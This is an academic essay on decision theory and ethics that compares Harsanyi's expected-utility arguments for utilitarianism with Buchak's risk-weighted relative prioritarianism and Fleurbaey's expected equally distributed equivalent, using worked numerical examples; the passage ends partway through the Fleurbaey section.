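# Attitudes to risk behind the veil of ignorance: Buchak, Fleurbaey and the challenge to Harsanyi's utilitarianism

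## Harsanyi's two arguments and where they assume expected utility

Utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total or average welfare. Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that welfare should be added up. The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding it up in the 1950s, drawing on the theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a decade earlier. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rank his result among the most important contributions to ethics of the twentieth century.

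Harsanyi gave two arguments for utilitarianism, and both assume that rational choice means maximising expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak drops that assumption for a chooser who does not know which member of society she will be, and concludes that the worse off should get priority. The economist Marc Fleurbaey keeps the assumption for individuals but places a weaker requirement on social choices. What we give up by making either change depends on where Harsanyi used the assumption.

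### The vocabulary of choice under risk

A prospect is an option whose result depends on which state of the world is true. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely. If Ann takes an umbrella, her welfare level (a number for how well off she is, comparable between people) is 3 in either weather. If she leaves it at home, her level is 4 in sunshine and 0 in rain. Each choice is a prospect. When several people are involved, a prospect gives each of them a welfare level in each state. The notation (4, 0) means that Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 0.

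The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. If Ann's utilities equal her welfare levels, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 3 and going without it has 2, so she should take it. But utilities need not equal welfare levels. They are derived from preferences, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate with fruit. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, we can give a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has utility 0.7. As long as her preferences meet a few consistency conditions, they rank every prospect by its expected utility on this scale.

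The most contested of these conditions is the sure-thing principle (a closely related condition, for prospects with given probabilities, is called independence). According to this principle, if two prospects have the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, two options might pay out according to whether a ball drawn is red, white or blue. Option A pays 3 on red and 3 on white, option B pays 5 on red and 1 on white, and both pay 0 on blue. Under the principle, anyone who picks A should still pick A if both options paid 9 on blue.

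Statewise dominance is weaker than the sure-thing principle. It requires only that a chooser pick a prospect if it has a better result in every state. A lighter umbrella that leaves Ann at 3.5 in either weather dominates the one that leaves her at 3. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, describes the sure-thing principle as the avoidance of dominated strategies, which makes it look almost trivial. But a chooser can respect dominance in every case and still violate the sure-thing principle by letting the payment on blue sway her.

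Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if everyone prefers one prospect to another, given the same probabilities, society should too, and if everyone is indifferent, society should be indifferent. If Ann and Bob both think rain is as likely as not, and both would rather hold their party indoors, then indoors is better. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato set out a theorem for the case where people instead form their own probabilities. If two people and society all maximise expected utility, society respects unanimous preferences, and the two people agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, then they must have either the same utilities or the same probabilities. Since real people differ in both, Harsanyi's results are safest where everyone uses the same probabilities.

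### The impartial observer

In a short 1953 note, Harsanyi asked what someone would choose for a society if she did not know her own place in it. John Rawls later named this situation the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi gives the example of a millionaire who favours capitalism because he has done well out of it, which is a personal preference. If the man had to choose between capitalism and socialism with an equal chance of occupying each social position under either system, his choice would be a moral judgement, because his own interests could no longer influence it.

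The rest is short. In a society of n people, the observer has a probability of 1/n of being each of them. If she is rational in the expected-utility sense, she ranks societies by

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

which is the average of everyone's utility. She also has to judge Ann's position by Ann's tastes and Bob's by Bob's, a condition that goes by the name of the principle of acceptance.

In one society Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 2, and in another Ann has 4 and Bob has 0. If utility equals welfare, the observer's expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 in the first society and ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 in the second. She is indifferent between them because Ann's gain of 2 in the unequal society exactly offsets Bob's loss of 2.

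Rawls put his own choosers behind almost the same veil but had them follow maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible, which selects (2, 2). Harsanyi, who considered maximin highly irrational, held that the two models rest on nearly identical assumptions and differ in their decision rule. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality* (1975), he fairly presented his own result as what we obtain *if* people in Rawls's original position maximise expected utility. That condition is the argument's weak point, because ignorance of one's place secures only impartiality. Indifference between (2, 2) and (4, 0) comes from the decision rule, and there are many rules between expected utility and maximin.

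### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added an argument that needs no veil. It has three premises:

- Each individual's preferences between prospects satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- Society's ranking of prospects satisfies them too. (For Harsanyi this ranking consists of the moral preferences of some person judging impartially.)
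- Ex ante Pareto holds.

It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, give or take a constant.

Why a sum? The following sketch compresses the proof that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give. Put Ann's and Bob's utilities on scales from 0 (worst result) to 1 (best), and write V(a, b) for the social value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the linked toss, heads brings (a, b) and tails brings (0, 0), so Ann and Bob win or lose together. In the split toss, heads brings (a, 0) and tails brings (0, b), so exactly one of them wins. Ann has an even chance of a and an even chance of 0 in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason. By ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good, and because society's ranking has the expected-utility form,

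½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b).

Hence V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

Each part is linear. Ann's scale was built so that she is indifferent between utility a for certain and a gamble that gives her best result with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, the two prospects are equally good by Pareto, and expected utility for society then gives V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same steps work for Bob, so V(a, b) = wa + vb, where w and v are fixed weights.

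Someone who minds unequal outcomes has a reason to favour the linked toss, at least when Ann and Bob would be equally well off with a and equally well off with b, since the split toss always leaves one of them worse off than the other. Ex ante Pareto rules out this concern for equality as a reason, because neither Ann nor Bob cares whether they both get the same outcome.

The theorem's proof assumes that people's results can be recombined freely. Harsanyi left this assumption unstated until 1992, though versions without it exist. The premises also don't make the weights equal, so Harsanyi adds a symmetry axiom. Karni and Weymark (2024) instead add an axiom of impartiality between two people with opposed preferences of equal strength, and obtain relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before summing.

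A simple example shows the theorem's force. Society can have (3, 3) for certain, or toss a coin for (8, 0) or (0, 8). Suppose it evaluates each final distribution by giving weight ¾ to the worse off and ¼ to the better off.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Each person's expectation | Weighted value in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 4 | 2 |

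If utility equals welfare, Ann and Bob both prefer the gamble, so by ex ante Pareto society should gamble. But by the weighted rule the gamble turns out worse whichever way the coin lands, so by statewise dominance society should take the sure option. Society therefore can't satisfy both Pareto and dominance while giving extra weight to the worse off. This conflict arises even if society satisfies dominance without maximising expected utility.

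The conflict can arise even when utility is not equated with welfare. Suppose that Ann and Bob are cautious and that their utility is the square root of their welfare. They now prefer the sure 3 (utility 1.73) to the gamble (expected utility 1.41), so the conflict disappears in this case. But it returns if they are offered a choice between (3.5, 3.5) for certain and an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9). Both prefer the gamble, which has an expected utility of 2, compared with 1.87 for the sure option. Yet the gamble's weighted value is 3 in each state, compared with 3.5 for the sure option.

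Relaxing Pareto slightly does not help much either. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets society rank one option below another even if it is at least as good for everyone, provided the gap is at most ε on society's utility scale. Society's utilities then stay within ε/2 of a weighted sum. A critic who keeps expected utility for society but wants a markedly different ranking must therefore accept overriding people's shared preferences by a wide margin in some cases.

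### Individuals, observer and society

Expected utility thus enters in separate places, and an objection to it in one place may leave the others alone.

The aggregation theorem needs to assume that individuals' preferences satisfy expected utility, because the linear step in the proof uses Ann's own expected-utility scale. The observer argument needs this assumption only in part. Mongin and Pivato point out that if only the observer obeys the axioms, the averaging formula still ranks outcomes that are certain but no longer ranks risky policies.

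The observer's choice differs because the averaging formula *is* her expected utility. Prasanta Pattanaik noticed in 1968 that the axioms build a particular attitude to risk into the observer. He added that such attitudes are a matter of taste, so different observers could reach different social rankings. Later writers, including Buchak, replaced the axioms. Mongin and Pivato describe one such proposal, by Gajdos and Kandil, in which the social ranking averages the minimum and the sum of individual utilities, a position between those of Rawls and Harsanyi.

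Harsanyi defended applying the expected utility axioms to society's ranking by arguing that our standards of rationality should be at least as high when we pursue the common interest as when we pursue our own. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he called the axioms inescapable for policy decisions. Peter Diamond had already disagreed in a 1967 comment on the aggregation theorem. Suppose either Ann or Bob can have an indivisible good, and whoever gets it has a welfare level of 4 while the other has 0. An impartial society is indifferent between giving it to Ann, which yields (4, 0), and giving it to Bob, which yields (0, 4). By the sure-thing principle, it must then also be indifferent between giving the good to Ann and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted the sure-thing principle for a person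 choosing for herself but rejected it for society.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that any such lottery is superfluous, since the great lottery of life has already given everyone an equal chance of being Ann. This will persuade few people who found the example compelling, because Bob's complaint is that he, as he now is, has no chance at all, and an imagined draw before his birth does not give him one.

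But Diamond's position can violate statewise dominance. If Ann's level is raised slightly, giving her the good yields (4.1, 0). This is better than (4, 0), and by impartiality better than (0, 4), so it beats the coin toss in both states. Anyone who values the fair chance at more than the extra 0.1 will still toss the coin, and so violate dominance, unless she counts having had a fair chance as part of the result. Diamond is concerned with ex ante evaluation, which considers how people's prospects are distributed before the uncertainty is resolved. The gamble between (8, 0) and (0, 8) is perfectly equal ex ante, because Ann and Bob face identical chances. It looks bad only in ex post evaluation, which considers the final distributions. Fleurbaey's criterion, which requires social evaluation to satisfy dominance and limits the Pareto principle, starts from the ex post view.

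### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen's objection concerns the numbers that go into the sum, not any of the premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) summarize Sen as holding that the theorems have hardly any relevance to social ethics. John Weymark's survey of the dispute, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), did much to persuade economists of this view, and the objection is now often named after both Sen and Weymark.

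Harsanyi adds up utilities that come from choices under risk, and his axioms don't guarantee that these equal the welfare that utilitarians add up. Let utility again be the square root of welfare, and compare (5, 5) with (10, 0). Total welfare is 10 in both, but the utilities sum to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome ranks higher by Harsanyi's theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the result in such a case is prioritarianism, on which a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarianism requires a further premise, which they call Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected welfare is higher. This premise implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe at first sight.

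Harsanyi answered that utilities of this sort explain people's attitudes to risk by how much they care about what they stand to gain or lose. If Mr X pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him about 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, perhaps because he needs the money for a deposit on a car. Harsanyi also argued that someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university must want the education very badly, and that society should give weight to that desire.

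The examples are plausible, but they assume the point at issue. Mongin and Pivato consider a person who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. We can write this as U(1000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0), but the inequality only restates her choice and doesn't show that the second $500 means more to her than the first. Cubing all of her utilities would preserve her ranking of every prospect and could change the comparison of differences. Mongin and Pivato add, reasonably, that this exposes a gap in the argument, which extra axioms can close, and does not prove that the utilities fail to measure welfare. On closing this gap, Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, combines Harsanyi's theorem with a parallel one about strength of preference and proves that the two kinds of utility must then coincide. Since they seem unrelated, he concludes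 that one of Harsanyi's axioms is far stronger than it looks.

Sen's objection leaves room for some views that give priority to the worse off, but not all. Mongin and Pivato note that even if the utilities do not measure welfare, social value is still a sum of terms, one for each person, so trade-offs within a group do not depend on how people outside it fare. Prioritarianism fits that form. The rule that weights the worse off ¾ and the better off ¼ does not, because the value of a gain to Ann depends on whether Bob is better or worse off than she is. Accepting such a rule requires giving up one of Harsanyi's premises.

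## Buchak's argument from risk aversion behind the veil

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) keeps Harsanyi's impartial observer and changes only how the observer weighs her chances. A cautious person cares more about how badly things could go for her than about how well. Behind the veil, a cautious observer therefore gives priority to the people who are worst off.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

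Buchak imagines someone who can keep a dull but stable job, worth 4 for certain, or join a start-up. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed spectacularly (0.01, utility 7). Its expected utility is

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01,

so an expected-utility maximiser takes the new job by a hair.

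We get the same number by adding up improvements instead of outcomes. She is certain of at least 1. She has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of one more. The sum is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) alters the multipliers. The chooser multiplies an improvement that has probability p by r(p), where r is her risk function. If the utilities run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

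REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

| Improvement | Weight if r(p) = p | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 more | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 1 more | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Value of the start-up | 4.01 | 3.1001 | 4.88 |

Someone with r(p) = p² stays in the old job, and someone with r(p) = √p leaves it. Buchak counts both as rational, because she requires only that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1, and that r never falls as p rises.

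An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious only through the shape of her utility function, for instance if her utility is the square root of her welfare. With REU, a person whose utility equals her welfare can still turn down the start-up, because r separately represents how she trades good outcomes against bad ones.

### From states to people

The probabilities can also be treated as shares of a population. Policy X leaves 20% of people at level 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, while policy Y puts everyone at 4. Average utilitarianism favours X by 4.01 to 4. If we instead weight each successive gain in level by p², where p is the share of the population that receives it, Y comes out ahead by 4 to 3.1001. Rank-weighted utilitarianism weights benefits in this way, and Buchak calls the weighting function an importance function. With p², the poorest fifth of the population gets 36% of the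 total weight and the richest hundredth gets 0.01%.

In a society of two, the better-off person gets r(½) = ¼ of the weight and the worse-off person gets ¾. This is the rule that conflicted with ex ante Pareto when Ann and Bob both preferred to gamble. It values (2, 2) at 2 and (4, 0) at 1, whereas Harsanyi's observer was indifferent between them.

This family ranges from Harsanyi's utilitarianism to Rawls's maximin. If the importance function is I(p) = p, everyone counts equally and the rule is utilitarianism. If I(p) is 0 for every p below 1, a benefit counts only when everybody gets it, and the rule is maximin. A utilitarian will let the worse-off person lose 1 if the better-off person gains more than 1. With the ¾–¼ weights, the gain has to be more than 3, and under maximin no gain is large enough.

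Rawls reached maximin by giving his choosers less information. They can't attach probabilities to social positions and know only which positions are better or worse. They divide up what he calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and apply maximin after securing basic liberties for everyone. Rawls thought maximin suited a chooser who has no probabilities, who cares little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee, and whose other options could turn out much worse than that minimum. Buchak says her view can accommodate this attitude to gains, as long as the chooser still cares about them somewhat.

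She calls her position relative prioritarianism. In ordinary prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit formulated, the weight of a person's gain depends only on her absolute level, so if Ann is at level 4, a small gain to her counts the same whether Bob is at 2 or at 8. With the ¾–¼ weights, it counts three times as much when Bob is at 8 as when he is at 2. Economists usually call such rules egalitarian because the weights depend on how people compare with others. But Buchak denies that inequality is bad in itself, and in *Relative priority* (2023) she also denies that being worse off than one's fellows is bad in itself. She holds that the worse off have stronger claims. Similarly, in her view, a cautious chooser cares only about outcomes, not about risk itself, but cares more about the bad outcomes.

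The results of policies X and Y are certain. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects to what the view implies when results are uncertain.

### The five premises and the Risk Principle

Buchak's argument runs as follows:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each position would be for the person in it.
2. They assign an equal probability to being each person.
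3. They maximise REU.
4. They have the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.
5. Their choices behind the veil determine how we ought to distribute benefits.

Buchak takes the common utilities and equal probabilities from Harsanyi without arguing for them. Since many risk functions are rational, people behind the veil could still disagree, with a bold chooser picking X and a cautious one picking Y. She uses Premise 4 to make them agree, and bases it on a principle about choosing for someone else.

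Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves him in moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. Let relief have a utility of 9, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 1. Heat and ice then both have an expected utility of 5, but with the risk function r(p) = p², heat has a risk-weighted expected utility of 3 and ice 4.5.

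Buchak thinks that he could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that you should choose ice for him, because you can't expose him to a risk you aren't sure he would take. But if the chance of a pulled muscle is 5%, heat is worth about 8.2 and ice about 4 even with r(p) = p², so you should apply the heat. She generalises the case in her Risk Principle, which is that when you choose for another person, you should use his own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

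"Within reason" excludes someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident. Her preferences are consistent, so decision theory doesn't rule them out, but she gives the worst case too much importance. Buchak also contrasts attitudes to risk with tastes. If you are buying ice cream for someone, learning that most people prefer chocolate is a reason to buy chocolate, but learning that most people would risk the heat isn't a reason to apply it to someone who may belong to a sizeable minority who would not. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak uses the same reasoning to argue that climate policy should give worse possible consequences more weight, but not all the weight.

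Buchak offers two justifications for bringing this principle behind the veil. One treats the cautious attitude as a condition of impartial judgement, like not knowing who you are. We already ask people behind the veil to set aside their affection for others, because if Alice is happiest when Bob does well, counting her happiness at his success would give Bob's interests double weight. We can likewise ask people to set aside their personal taste for risk. We can then tell each citizen that she would have chosen this policy herself had she not known her identity and attitudes.

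The other justification starts from the complaints people could make about a choice that turns out badly for them. If you apply heat and the muscle turns out to be pulled, your acquaintance can ask why you didn't use ice, and "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. If you apply ice and it was a spasm, he can also complain, but "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a decent answer. A choice that turns out badly always needs some justification, and more when the person ends up in a worse state. Buchak extends this to citizens who would have done better under another policy. Rawls observed that utilitarianism asks the poor to accept having less so that the rich can have still more. Buchak agrees, but adds that the rich can complain too. They could fairly easily accept having 20 less so that the poor have 10 more, but perhaps not having 2,000 less for the same gain.

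### What the chooser knows

The assumption of common utilities is the less troubling of the two that Buchak borrows. REU represents caution separately from utility, which removes one source of the gap that Sen saw between utility and welfare, but we still need a way to compare Ann's welfare with Bob's.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges the assumption of equal probabilities. He focuses on the choice of principles for a society's basic institutions, the case that mattered most to Rawls. An equal chance of being each person gives the chooser a definite chance of being in the upper class only if she knows how large that class will be. Its size depends on which principles she chooses, since a steep income tax produces different classes from a light one. So she must know how many people would end up in each position under every candidate principle, and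 Weithman doubts that anyone could. To predict the classes under average utilitarianism, for example, she would have to know what wages would attract enough firefighters and teachers, which depends on how much different people value leisure and how prone they are to envy. He admits that he can't prove such knowledge impossible.

Buchak had anticipated this objection in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). In the passages that Weithman quotes, she imagines discovering a law of human behaviour under which a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two. Knowing this wouldn't tempt anyone to favour herself, so there is no reason to hide it. If class sizes turn out not to matter morally, the decision rule can ignore them.

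Weithman replies that the veil has purposes besides impartiality. Any such law would hold only under particular conditions of culture, technology and bargaining power. Principles that people chose in light of those conditions would suit only that society, and its citizens couldn't use them to criticise the conditions, some of which may be unjust. Buchak does not appear to have answered him in print.

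Weithman's objection is serious if the task is to choose constitutional principles before knowing anything about the society. It is much weaker against Harsanyi's task of ranking distributions. Policy X is simply the distribution with 20% of people at level 1, 50% at level 4 and so on, so comparing it with Y requires no forecasting. Weithman himself allows that Buchak's framework may suit narrower questions, such as how to share out scarce medical resources.

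A chooser might also have some idea of her chances without being sure of them. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, compares a coin you know is fair with one you know has either two heads or two tails. You should be equally confident of heads in both cases, but many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. This preference for known chances over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson argues that it is a form of risk aversion, because the fair coin gives heads a chance of ½, while the other coin gives it a chance of 0 or 1, which is the same on average but more spread out. Since many reasonable people are averse to ambiguity, choosers behind the veil should be too by Buchak's own standard of maximum reasonable caution, but REU can't represent this attitude.

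The theory that Stefánsson uses instead lets the value of an outcome depend on what the chances were. Behind the veil these chances are population shares, so the value of being well off depends on how many other people are. If D is a distribution in which a share αᵢ of people belongs to group i, its value is

α₁u(group 1, given D) + … + αₙu(group n, given D).

In his illustration, two groups of equal size have utilities of 9 and 4 if we ignore the distribution, but 3 and 2 if we take it into account. The value of the distribution is their average, 2.5. He calls the view distribution-sensitive utilitarianism and classes it as egalitarian. He also proves that if people behind the veil care about ambiguity, their choices can't support either standard utilitarianism or Parfit's prioritarianism.

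The proof is sound, but the step to egalitarianism is doubtful. In social terms, a bet on the fair coin is a society in which half the people are certain to be well off and half badly off. A bet on the other coin is an even chance that everyone is well off or everyone is badly off. Someone who dislikes ambiguity prefers the divided society, but a concern for equality favours the alternative, which leaves everyone equal however things turn out. Stefánsson's formula leaves room for egalitarian values, but aversion to ambiguity alone seems to work against them. He also accepts that a critic could insist on precise probabilities behind the veil. Buchak has a reason to do so, since she uses equal probabilities to represent equal treatment, not to estimate the facts.

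### Whether REU is rational

Buchak's main argument for REU is that you can know how much you value each outcome and how likely each one is without knowing how to combine the two. Taking the average is one way, and she sees no special reason to prefer it.

Some well-known choices also support her view. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953. It violates the sure-thing principle, so no assignment of utilities makes it fit expected utility. REU can accommodate it. For example, if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², the sure million has an REU of 1 and the gamble 0.9901, while the 10% chance of $5 million has an REU of 0.02 and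 the 11% chance of $1 million 0.0121.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, dispute this advantage. They argue that REU applies only when descriptions of outcomes include everything the chooser cares about, and that it then has difficulty accounting for the preferences Allais described. A million dollars doesn't settle how the rest of your life will go, so even the "sure" prize is a gamble. If they are right, Buchak loses some evidence that reasonable people follow REU. This doesn't affect her calculation behind the veil, because the outcomes there are whole lives at fixed levels. The deeper disagreement is about the sure-thing principle, and anyone who sides with Harsanyi on it will reject premise 3 however people choose between Allais's lotteries.

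### From one stranger to many people

Even if Buchak is right about the ice example, the weights we apply to one stranger's possible futures might be the wrong weights to apply to different people.

Heat may also seem wrong because it would cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled, whereas ice would merely fail to relieve a spasm. If we choose ice because we are reluctant to cause harm, the case doesn't support weighting outcomes by their rank, and it has little bearing on a choice between two policies when neither is the status quo. Buchak discussed a similar puzzle in a July 2026 lecture. According to ANU School of Philosophy's *'Taking Risks for Others', a succesful Jack Smart Lecture* (2026), she asked why we may not impose a risk on someone without consent but may sometimes deny him a chance of a benefit. She answered by connecting choices for others to distribution between people,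 and held that the two subjects support each other. Her abstract for another talk that month (Buchak, 2026) likewise argues for a "tight connection" between them.

This may be the better way to defend the view, but it limits whom the argument can persuade. In the 2017 article, the Risk Principle was supposed to give people with no settled opinion about distribution a reason to favour the worse off. If part of the support for the principle comes from our views about distribution, a convinced utilitarian has less reason to accept the principle or to favour the worse off.

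The two cases also differ in what we can say to the person who loses. You can tell your acquaintance that the heat might have helped *him*, but you can tell Ann, at the bottom of an unequal society, only that the arrangement helps Bob. This seems to be a reason to give worse-off people at least as much weight as we give the worse of one person's possible futures, and perhaps more. So even if the Risk Principle is right about the direction of the weighting, it is hard to see why the two sets of weights should be exactly equal, as Buchak's conclusion requires.

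The principle may also be too strict for a single person. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even when it doesn't maximise expected utility, and that this is easier to justify when all the options are bad. If so, caution is not always required, and people behind the veil who faced only bad distributions might not agree.

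Buchak's definition of "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" raises a technical difficulty. In a note, Buchak defines it by taking, for each probability p, the lowest value of r(p) that any reasonable person has. One reasonable person may be most cautious about long shots and another about near-certainties, so the combined function can represent more caution than anyone actually has. Convexity guarantees more weight to each worse-off rank, but the combined function need not be convex, though Buchak tentatively assumes it is.

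The choice of attitude matters a great deal for premise 5, the authority of choices behind the veil. Buchak notes that choosers with the attitude typical of our society would put extra weight on the very best off as well as the very worst off, because people tend to overweight small chances of extreme outcomes. De Coninck and Van De Putte, in *Original position arguments*, describe an emerging view that arguments of this kind may not single out one principle of justice, though they help to sort our intuitions about fair procedure. Buchak's argument fits that description because she offers it partly as a template that readers can use with a different default attitude to derive a different rule.

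### Separate persons and Nord's survey

Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. I may accept pain today for a benefit tomorrow because the benefit is mine, but a gain to Bob does not compensate Ann for her loss. Buchak, who also moves from one person's choice to a social rule, seems open to the same charge.

Buchak answers that individuals have a freedom that society lacks. Ann may take more risks than the default attitude recommends, because she is the one who will suffer if they go badly. Nobody has the same freedom to move welfare from Ann to Bob. So there are many acceptable attitudes to risk, but only one correct set of weights between people. This does distinguish the two kinds of choice, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that the correct weights between people can't come from a one-person case.

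Buchak finds some support in a 1993 survey by the health economist Erik Nord, whose subjects judged how to distribute health benefits. On her reading, they counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but most were far less cautious about their own health. She explains this by saying that the weights between people match the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and nearly everyone is less cautious than that. She takes the survey as some support for the Risk Principle too, since expected utility behind the veil doesn't match the subjects' judgements.

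The evidence is thin, as she partly concedes. The researchers assumed that their subjects maximised expected utility and treated departures from it as error, so the survey doesn't measure caution cleanly. It also didn't test how cautious a person can reasonably be. With two groups of equal size, weights of five to one mean that r(½) = ⅙, and a person with that attitude would value an even chance of 12 or 0 the same as a sure 2. That may still be reasonable, but a survey about sharing health care between patients can't show whether it is.

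Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued that our weights should shift when we move from one person's possible futures to a conflict between several people. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, explain the shift by autonomy, which matters when only one person's life is at stake. This is close to Buchak's point that Ann may take her own risks. But as Agmon and Hitchens point out, Otsuka and Voorhoeve assume that we know nothing about the preferences of the person we are choosing for. In that case the Risk Principle requires us to be as cautious for one stranger as we are under the importance function when we choose between many people. Buchak can explain why people are bolder for themselves than for society, but she has to deny that the weights shift between choosing for one stranger and choosing for many people.

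## Choosing between policies with uncertain results: Fleurbaey's criterion and Nebel's objection to Buchak

Buchak's rule ranks distributions whose results are certain. Most policies have uncertain results, and for these, giving priority to the worse off can make ex ante Pareto conflict with statewise dominance, as in the choice between a sure (3, 3) and a gamble on (8, 0) or (0, 8). In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), Fleurbaey keeps statewise dominance and limits the Pareto principle. Nebel's objection implies that Buchak can't easily do the same. I assume throughout that everyone has the same probabilities and the same attitude to risk.

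### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey finds a serious fault in each of the standard approaches. Utilitarians are indifferent to inequality.

Ex ante egalitarians care about equality between people's expected levels of welfare, and they can approve a policy even when all its possible results are worse. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will either help the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. In both cases, welfare ends up distributed much worse. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless.

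Ex post prioritarians avoid this mistake. They maximise the expected sum of, for instance, the square roots of people's final welfare levels. But they override unanimous preferences even when no inequality can arise. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a welfare level of 2 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance that both get 5 or both get 0. Both prefer the gamble because it gives each of them an expected welfare of 2.5. Ex post prioritarians reject it because the expected sum of square roots is 2.24 for the gamble and 2.83 for the sure option.

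To avoid all three faults, Fleurbaey keeps expected utility for individuals. He assumes that a person's expected welfare level measures her interest in a risky prospect. His conditions on society's ranking are:

- **Statewise dominance.** This now covers ties too, so a prospect with results at least as good in every state is at least as good.
- **Pareto for no risk.** If the results are certain and everyone is better off in one of them, that one is better.
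- **Pareto for equal risk.** If two prospects each leave everyone equally well off in every state, the one with the higher expected level is better.

He defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares your values and knows the true state. If one prospect is better in every state, you already know she would recommend it.

The equally distributed equivalent of a distribution is the level at which an equal distribution would be just as good. To find it in the square-root version, we average the square roots of people's levels and square the result. For (4, 0), the roots are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and 1 squared is 1. So (4, 0) is as good as (1, 1).

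Fleurbaey's first theorem is that society must rank prospects by the expected value of this number,

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ,

where pₛ is the probability of state s and eₛ is the equally distributed equivalent of its result. To see why, take any prospect and give everyone the equally distributed equivalent in each state. By dominance the new prospect is as good as the old one. But now everyone bears the same risk, so by Pareto for equal risk we can compare it with others by its expected level. (Strictly, ties require a further assumption of continuity.) Harsanyi assumed that society maximises expected utility. Fleurbaey assumes only dominance for society and derives the expectation from a narrow Pareto principle.

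| Heads | Tails | Expected equally distributed equivalent | Expected sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.24 |

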